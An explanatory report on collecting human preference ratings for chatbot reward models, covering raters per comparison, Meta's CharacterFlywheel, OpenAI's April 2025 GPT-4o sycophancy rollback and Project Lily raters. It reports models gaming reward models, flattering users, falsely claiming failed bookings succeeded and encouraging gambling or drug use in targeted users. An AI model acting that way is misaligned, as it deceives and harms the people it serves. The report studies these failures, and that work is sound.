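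Each version used a different set of pairs, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The benefit of unaided human judgment is therefore uncertain, but the benefit of the full procedure is much larger than 0.6 points. Raters had to use a search engine for factual questions, and they used an AI model to run code. Sending a difficult comparison to a person may achieve little if they cannot check the answer.

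### More comparisons or more raters

A router selects which comparisons people should judge, but not how many people should judge each one. A developer who can afford 3,000 human judgments could have one person judge each of 3,000 comparisons or three people judge each of 1,000.

Assume that one response is always better, that each rater independently picks it 84% of the time, and that preparing a comparison costs nothing. Because each wrong label cancels out a right one, a set of labels carries about as much information as a smaller set without errors:

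equivalent error-free labels = n × (2q − 1)²

where n is the number of comparisons and q the share of labels that are right. The formula works best for estimating simple patterns, such as how often the response with an example is better, when the answer is close to half the time.

| Plan for 3,000 judgments | Comparisons | Correct labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater each | 3,000 | 84% | 1,387 |
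| Three raters each, majority label | 1,000 | 93% | 744 |
| Two raters, and a third if they disagree | 1,322 | 93% | 984 |

One rater per comparison is clearly best. By this formula, one rater beats a majority of three at any accuracy above chance, as long as new comparisons are free. The third plan produces the same labels as the second but saves a judgment whenever the first two raters agree.

The result changes when comparisons are expensive to prepare, for example because experts write the prompts or an AI agent has to complete a long task. If preparing a comparison costs as much as five judgments, the same budget pays for 500 comparisons with one rater each, equivalent to 231 error-free labels, or 375 with three raters each, equivalent to 279. Three raters are better once preparation costs more than about 2.3 judgments, or about 0.7 judgments if raters are right only 60% of the time.

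Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Get Another Label?*, where they trained ordinary classifiers on standard datasets with simulated labelling errors. Repeated labelling sometimes improved the classifiers, and it had a considerable advantage once the items themselves cost something. When labels were very noisy, it could help even if they were not especially cheap. The formula above does not cover this last case because it assumes that a model averages out individual errors, whereas a flexible model may memorise them.

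They found that choosing which items to label again was generally better still. One of their measures of an item's uncertainty is the probability that the majority vote is wrong, assuming every possible split of opinion was equally likely before the votes. This probability is 25% after one vote, 6% after three unanimous votes, and 31% after a 2–1 vote. A simpler measure based only on the share of votes would treat one vote and three unanimous votes as equally certain.

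More recent studies mostly concern evaluation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how consistently the same systems were ranked when a study was repeated. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 combinations of dataset and budget and found that spreading labels across more items was better in all 15, and significantly better in 14. On three datasets of emotion labels, the second extra label on an item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

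*Forest vs Tree* (2025) gives different advice for tests that account for human disagreement. Pandita, Korn and colleagues looked for the smallest number of judgments that could reliably show which of two models was better. On every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough for at least one measure, but the best plan almost always used more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare a model's predictions with the full spread of human answers benefited most from extra raters, because one or two votes show little about how a group divides.

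Even those numbers may be too low, since a rater's habits affect every item they rate. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

A developer who mainly wants to train a reward model can therefore have one rater judge each comparison and a second rater judge a small random sample of them. With 3,000 judgments, that could mean 2,700 comparisons, 300 of them judged twice, so that a tenth of the judgments go towards measuring agreement.

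### What selection can distort

The comparisons that a router sends to people are not typical of what users ask, so an AI judge tested only on them can look much worse than it is. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard. An AI judge agrees with people on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 91% overall. If the router sends people 800 hard comparisons and 200 easy ones, the AI judge will agree with them on only 63% of those 1,000 comparisons.

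The developer can correct this by counting each easy comparison in the sample 45 times and each hard one 1.25 times to match the full set, which brings the estimate back to 91%. This only works if every kind of comparison has some chance of selection. If the router sends people only the highest-ranked comparisons, weighting can't show what they would have said about the rest. A separate random sample avoids this problem and can also reveal mistakes on comparisons that the router misclassified as easy.

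Selection can also make the raters' work harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that questions chosen only for their informativeness can be hard for people to answer. It also recommends variety, because a batch of the most informative questions may contain many near-duplicates. The simulated raters in the Google studies never became tired or confused, so those studies may overstate the savings with real people.

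Some comparisons are uncertain because people want different things, and more judgments will not settle them. Suppose a developer keeps adding raters until one response leads by three votes. If each rater is right 84% of the time, this takes 4.4 judgments on average. If people are evenly split, it takes nine on average, and chance still decides the winner. The measure that Sheng and colleagues used has the same weakness, because an item with equal votes on both sides gets the highest possible uncertainty no matter how many people have judged it.

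Unlike a single reward model's score gap, an ensemble can in principle distinguish a lack of knowledge from an even split, as in the example of the ten reward models. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to predict disagreement, as they did, is cheaper than having several people judge every pair. A developer could use such a model to choose which pairs should get several votes and have their split recorded, although its predictions are still far from reliable.

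## Meta's CharacterFlywheel: testing unanimous labels for a deployed chatbot

Meta runs chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that play characters, including ones created by users. In March 2026, Meta's researchers described CharacterFlywheel, the process they used to make the language model behind these characters more engaging over 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. People differ about what they find engaging, so the team tested whether raters had to agree before their judgments were worth using. Unanimous labels made it easier to see whether a reward model had improved, but they were hardly better than single judgments for training one.

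### From user chats to a new version

The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. The cycle after the launch worked roughly as follows:

1. Sample conversations from user traffic and internal test chats, and filter out unsafe or identifying material.
2. Have raters compare responses for how engaging they are. Raters also marked responses that broke a character's instructions, and edited some of them.
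3. Add the new comparisons to the earlier ones and train new reward models.
4. Generate several responses to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one if its score reaches a fixed threshold, a method called rejection sampling. Train Llama 3.1 70B to imitate these responses, along with other material.
5. Train the model further with a little DPO, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then with reinforcement learning.
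6. Test the new version on users for a week. Typically 10% of traffic went to the new version and 10% to the current one.

The reward models needed a steady supply of new ratings. A model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in the September batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. A model trained on data up to the end of December predicted 73% to 76% in all four batches.

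The live tests measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth, which is how much the people who used them did so. The table shows the change in each compared with the version then in use. It also shows how often two reward models, one for internal chats and one for user chats, scored the new version's response above the previous version's:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | New version preferred, internal chats | New version preferred, user chats |
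|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

On each measure, seven of the eight versions showed gains, but only five of those gains were statistically significant. The tests compared whole versions, so they can't show how much the ratings contributed. Version 9, for example, introduced image generation, which the team credits with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to the whole version's gain.

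Version 12 was the clearest failure. The reward model for user chats strongly preferred it to its predecessor, but users who chatted with it chatted less. The team concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and decided to keep the rate at which that model prefers a new version below 65%, ideally around 60%. That limit doesn't separate good versions from bad ones very well, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. The conflict between the two reward models sets version 12 apart more clearly, since the internal model clearly rated no other version worse than its predecessor. The team now treats such a conflict as a warning too.

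### Unanimous, conflicting and random labels

For the experiment on agreement, three raters independently judged each of a set of response pairs from user traffic. The team prepared the training data in three ways:

- Unanimous: keep only the pairs on which all three raters agreed.
- All labels: keep every rater's judgment, even when they conflict.
- One random label: keep every pair, with the judgment of one of its three raters chosen at random.

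The team trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the data. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model compares the two. It then tested them on pairs it had held back, once with a random rater's label for each pair and once using only unanimous pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the same response as the label:

| Training data | Pointwise, random test labels | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, random test labels | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs |
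|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The baseline did better than guessing, so it was presumably an existing reward model that had not seen this data.

On the unanimous test pairs, training raised accuracy by about four points for the pointwise models and five to six for the pairwise ones. The method of preparing the training labels changed accuracy by less than one point. Unanimous labels were slightly better than random ones for the pairwise model and slightly worse for the pointwise model. Without margins of error, there is no reason to think either difference is real.

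The result for random labels matters most to a developer because these labels need only one judgment per pair, whereas finding the unanimous pairs takes three. A developer who collects single judgments could pay for a third as many ratings and get about the same reward model, or spend the savings on new pairs. The team did not test spending the savings on new pairs, which might have shown an advantage for single judgments.

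The three training sets also differed in size. If Meta's raters had only two options and agreed with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, they would have been unanimous on about 60% of pairs. The unanimous set would then have achieved its result with about 40% fewer pairs. The unanimous labels may well have been better, with the smaller number of examples cancelling out the benefit.

### Why agreement matters more in a test

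The pointwise models hardly seemed to improve when measured against random test labels. Meta's researchers conclude that single judgments are too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved, although they can still be used to train one.

A reward model partly averages out raters' errors during training, but a wrong label in a test set counts against a model that made the right choice. A larger test set makes the score more precise but doesn't stop correct choices from being marked wrong.

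Suppose again that 60% of pairs are unanimous and raters split 2–1 on the rest. A model that always picks the majority's choice scores 100% on the unanimous pairs. Scored on all pairs against one randomly chosen label each, it gets 87%, because on a third of the split pairs the label comes from the dissenting rater. If training raises accuracy on unanimous pairs by four points and doesn't change it on split pairs, the score on random labels rises by 2.4 points.

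The case for unanimous test pairs is weaker than Meta suggests, however. The pairwise models did improve on random labels, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. In the example, each unanimous pair requires five ratings on average, since three people judge every pair and only 60% of pairs qualify. Random labels need about three times as many test pairs to detect the same improvement, but only one rating per pair, so they require fewer ratings in total. Unanimous pairs make more sense when pairs are scarce, or when the developer wants a test on which a perfect model could score 100%.

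For tests that account for the variation in people's answers, however, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items.

Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for their recommendation to test general ability only on items where people agree: divisive prompts can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. They used a reward model that predicts disagreement to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. In 21 of them, the models' responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five.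 But a test that leaves out divisive prompts can't measure how well a chatbot serves people who disagree with the majority.

Meta's researchers limit their conclusion to engagement and say that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement in training. NVIDIA's results fit this caution, since removing contested tasks improved its reward model on a benchmark where one response counts as correct.

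The team did require agreement for one kind of training data. Its chatbots can send a picture without being asked, and raters judged whether a picture suited that point in the conversation and whether the description given to the image generator reflected the earlier conversation. Several people reviewed each example, and the team kept only those with high agreement on both questions. It did so because it considered these judgments especially subjective, though it also thought subjectivity was why looser agreement had worked for engagement. The experiment on text doesn't show whether the stricter rule was worthwhile for images.

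### Choosing prompts by reward score

Meta also had to decide which of its many user conversations to use for reinforcement learning. In describing the training process, the researchers mention two signs that the chatbot was struggling with a prompt: low reward scores and scores that varied widely between responses. Elsewhere, they explain that low average scores had proved unreliable and that they used variance instead.

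The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 can mean different things for different prompts. In Meta's data, longer conversations tended to get lower scores. Choosing prompts with low average scores therefore selected four times too many romantic and other role-play conversations.

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to one prompt scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and four responses to another scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first prompt has the lower average, but its responses are rated almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The second prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1.58, so training on it can teach the chatbot to write more responses like the best ones.

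Independent work supports using variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives a chatbot's responses similar scores, reinforcement learning is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts that the reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt's group of responses. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. These results concern only how fast the reward rises, not whether people like the chatbot more. A wide spread could also mean that the reward model is misjudging some responses.

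The threshold in Meta's rejection sampling has the same weakness as average scores, because it applies one standard to all prompts. But score differences between prompts carry some information about quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses across many prompts from NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset. Raters had scored the selected responses 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers subtracted each prompt's typical score before selecting, the selected responses were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower. A fixed threshold may therefore still find good responses, even if it takes too few from long conversations.

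Meta has stronger evidence for using recent conversations. In a live test, the team compared two chatbots trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%.

### Predicting whether users will continue

Meta also trained models on user signals to predict whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions and the reward model trained on raters' comparisons largely agreed on which versions were better. The scores apparently kept rising up to version 12, so the team would not have detected that version's failure from them.

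The team found four reasons not to use these predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning:

- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta's researchers compare the result to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
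- The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict feedback by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta therefore used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling. These scores can influence which of a limited number of responses the chatbot learns to imitate, but the chatbot can't keep changing its behaviour to raise the predicted number of thumbs-up.

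Another Meta team had tried the direct approach. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which responses from the company's assistant, Meta AI, would receive a heart emoji. Only about one response in 1,000 did. They then added this prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a larger weight:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
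|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. Users often gave hearts to friendly goodbyes, and the chatbot with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

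The same predictions were much more useful for evaluation. Across ten versions of the assistant not trained to get hearts, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using this average to check new versions before release, together with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Selecting responses by user signals can still have a large effect. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this at Chai, a company whose chatbots also play characters. The simplest version of the method labelled a response as engaging if the user replied to it. The chatbot then generated several responses each time and sent the one predicted to be most engaging. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. But the researchers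 trained and tested the system on engagement, so these results don't show that the responses were better in any other way.

### Length, emoji and stock phrases

Raters and users may prefer a response for its style, and training can then exaggerate that style. Meta's team tracked features such as length, lists, emoji and phrases like "I feel like". The team checked whether each was more common in responses raters chose than in those they rejected, and in responses rejection sampling kept than in those it discarded. It also measured these features in the chatbot's output after each stage of training.

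These checks led to several corrections. The chatbot overused phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", so the team wrote a program to remove many of them from the training data, which cut repetitive phrases in live chats by 60%. A penalty for long responses, along with other changes, cut cases of endless repetition by 58%. Average response length stayed between 41 and 68 tokens (words or parts of words) across all 15 versions.

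Emoji were harder to control. The team removed them from responses before scoring, so that they could not directly raise the reward model's scores. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta's researchers attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation, and they now clean those messages as well. Another possibility is that the reward model gave higher scores to cheerful wording, which tends to come with emoji.

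The researchers also say that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and that they then changed the instructions to raters. But in their detailed figures, the share of responses with emoji was lower in version 11 (16%) and version 12 (17%) than in version 10 (20%) or version 1 (28%). The reported rise and the detailed figures may be based on different sets of prompts.

### What engagement leaves out

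Meta's live tests can't show whether someone uses a chatbot more because it is good company, because it flatters them, or because they find it hard to stop. The team also monitored other qualities. For example, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an AI judge.

Some abilities got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. Meta reports that general instruction-following improved from 59.2% to 84.8%, but the standard model scored 87.5%, so the team had mostly recovered an ability that the chatbot's early versions had lost.

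All of this evidence comes from Meta's description of its own product. The company has not released the conversations or ratings, or said how many pairs were in the agreement experiment, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or calculate how much of the difference between the labels is due to chance. By contrast, Irvine and colleagues released an anonymised dataset of 50 million partial conversations from Chai, another commercial chatbot, recording whether users replied, asked for another response or gave a rating.

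## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: adding users' ratings to the reward

Meta kept its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up out of reinforcement learning, partly because they encouraged flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this behaviour, in which a model praises users or agrees with them when it should correct them.

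### What changed in training

OpenAI explained the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). In reinforcement learning, the company scores each response with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The signals it chooses and the weight it gives each one shape how the model behaves.

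The April update combined changes that had looked beneficial individually, among them better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not say what the primary signal measured, how much weight each signal had, or how it turned the ratings into a score. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the update may have expanded the role of these ratings rather than introduced them.

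### How a larger weight changes the winner

Suppose a user is convinced that a business plan will make money, although its costs exceed its income. An honest response points this out, and a flattering one praises the plan. The main reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and a model that predicts users' approval scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The total reward is

R = main score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on approval. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the best possible trained model, with β = 0.1 and both responses equally likely before training:

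| Weight on approval (w) | Honest response | Flattering response | How often the trained model is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 5% |

The flattering response gets the higher combined reward once w exceeds 0.5, even though the main reward model still scores the honest one higher by the same margin. If the main scores differed by 0.02, a weight of just over 0.03 would be enough. A small weight on approval can therefore change the model's behaviour wherever the main reward model gives competing responses nearly equal scores.

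Several changes can also combine to put a flattering response ahead of an honest one, even when no single change would. If the honest response leads by 0.30 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12, the honest response stays ahead after any two changes but falls behind after all three. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved:

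| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy |
| Live test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |

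*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred the responses of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This suggests a more specific warning than OpenAI's post describes, although the Slack discussion may not have counted as formal testing.

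OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good test results. It launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Its process also gave more weight to quantitative results, since safety tests could block a launch but the review of general behaviour was less formal.

The live test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just rewarded. A good result showed that training had made the model more popular, but not that its answers were better. At Meta, a live test revealed version 12's failure because users chatted less. A live test can't reveal flattery in the same way if users respond to it by giving more approval and returning more often. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but of the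 three kinds of evidence, only they revealed the problem.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with the conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

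That version, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about that update in particular.

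### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knows first-hand what went into the update, what its tests showed, that it had no launch test for sycophancy, and why it went ahead with the release. It is more tentative about the cause, saying in an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

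OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model without the thumbs data, then without each of the other changes, and measuring sycophancy each time. It published no such comparison. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy GG already showed.

In the closest published experiment, run on Meta AI, Han and colleagues varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Besides the lower helpfulness described earlier, the safety score fell and the tone became more cheerful. This shows that an approval reward can change a model's personality when the other weights stay the same. However, the experiment did not measure how often the model agreed with false claims, and people give hearts and thumbs-up for different reasons.

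ChatGPT's memory is another possible cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found a broad effect. Putting a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, and the experiment did not reproduce ChatGPT's memory.

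### Training on simulated approval

Before the incident, researchers had warned about training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from users simulated by other AI models, which rated conversations from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these, then repeated the process with new conversations.

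The chatbot learned to tell users that it had made their booking even when the booking tool had failed. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage habits such as gambling and drug use if users rewarded this. It did so even when only 2% of the simulated users gave such rewards. It identified those users from cues in their background information and gave the rest appropriate advice.

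Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot then stopped lying to users and steered them away from booking instead. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A general sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked, might therefore have caught HH's widespread flattery but could miss behaviour aimed at a few people.

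The researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful answers could earn approval, and some were unrealistic, such as one in which a booking tool always failed. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so with real users.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over those that correct the user. After ideal training, the share that agree is

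p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

This is higher than p whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and m₁ is twice m₀, the share rises to 33%. The exponential gives high scores extra influence, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

The researchers then tested public reward models on questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. A developer can therefore check in advance where a reward model favours sycophancy.

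### Do people prefer agreement?

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters do, because users may believe the mistake in their prompt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They had an AI model grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

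| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment: recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is right. The large gap among Chatbot Arena users on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and instructions.

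Two experiments show that people can be less satisfied with a more accurate chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with a randomly assigned chatbot, and another 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. All the chatbots used GPT-5.4-mini, with different instructions. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the "objective" version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

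The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, so people seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery. The quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI model, did not differ significantly either. A developer choosing by satisfaction alone would have rejected the most accurate version.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

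Human preferences are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

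*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours in 13 versions of open models: shifting towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text already showed the first behaviour. The second was largely absent from those models but appeared in every version with further training, which includes imitation of sample answers as well as preference training.

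These findings make it less likely that user ratings introduced sycophancy into GPT-4o. They do not rule out that the ratings made it much worse, because neither study trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems, including problems with personality. It committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgments even when live tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. In its first post, OpenAI had said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

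OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline test in which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

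These are large improvements by OpenAI's own measure, but training had rewarded the model for doing well on a sycophancy score. If the tests used a similar score, they would miss the same kinds of sycophancy, much as the live test of HH had the same bias as the thumbs data. The comparison is also between two different models, so it can't show how much the new reward contributed.

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with a false belief. It is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the business-plan example with w = 0.6, subtracting 0.06 from the flattering response's score would make the two responses equally likely, as they were before training. A larger penalty would be needed to make the model more honest than it was before training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model could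 learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

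## Contract raters for ChatGPT and Gemini: scores, explanations and required agreement

OpenAI now pays contractors to mark down sycophantic responses, the fault that made it withdraw its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The work, known internally as Project Lily, became public in September 2026, when the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which described leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. A year earlier, the Guardian had interviewed people who rate Google's chatbot, Gemini. Both investigations show the conditions in which commercial raters work, which published datasets rarely record, but neither measured whether the ratings improved a model.

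### Rating a stranger's conversation

Hundreds of contractors work on Project Lily. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and completes three stages:

1. Read a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT generated.

Writing the summary makes raters decide what the prompt means before they judge anything. The summaries could also help explain disagreements, because two raters who prefer different responses and write different summaries probably understood the request differently. Zhang and colleagues found such differences in understanding in about a fifth of the contested pairs they examined.

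Under one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Patel (2026), in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, lists faults that raters look for, including "AI-speak", condescension, emoji and sycophancy. ChatGPT also must not claim human experience. It may write "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like" or a phrase beginning "as a chef".

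The guide mentions accuracy, but Patel reports that raters flag only obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams check facts. If so, a pleasant response with a subtle error could score highly on Project Lily, and OpenAI would need another reward signal to penalise the error.

Contract raters did not write the prompts, so they have less reason to reward flattery than the users whose thumbs-up data was used in the GPT-4o update. But they also can't tell whether the advice worked, and they have to guess how much warmth the user would have found appropriate.

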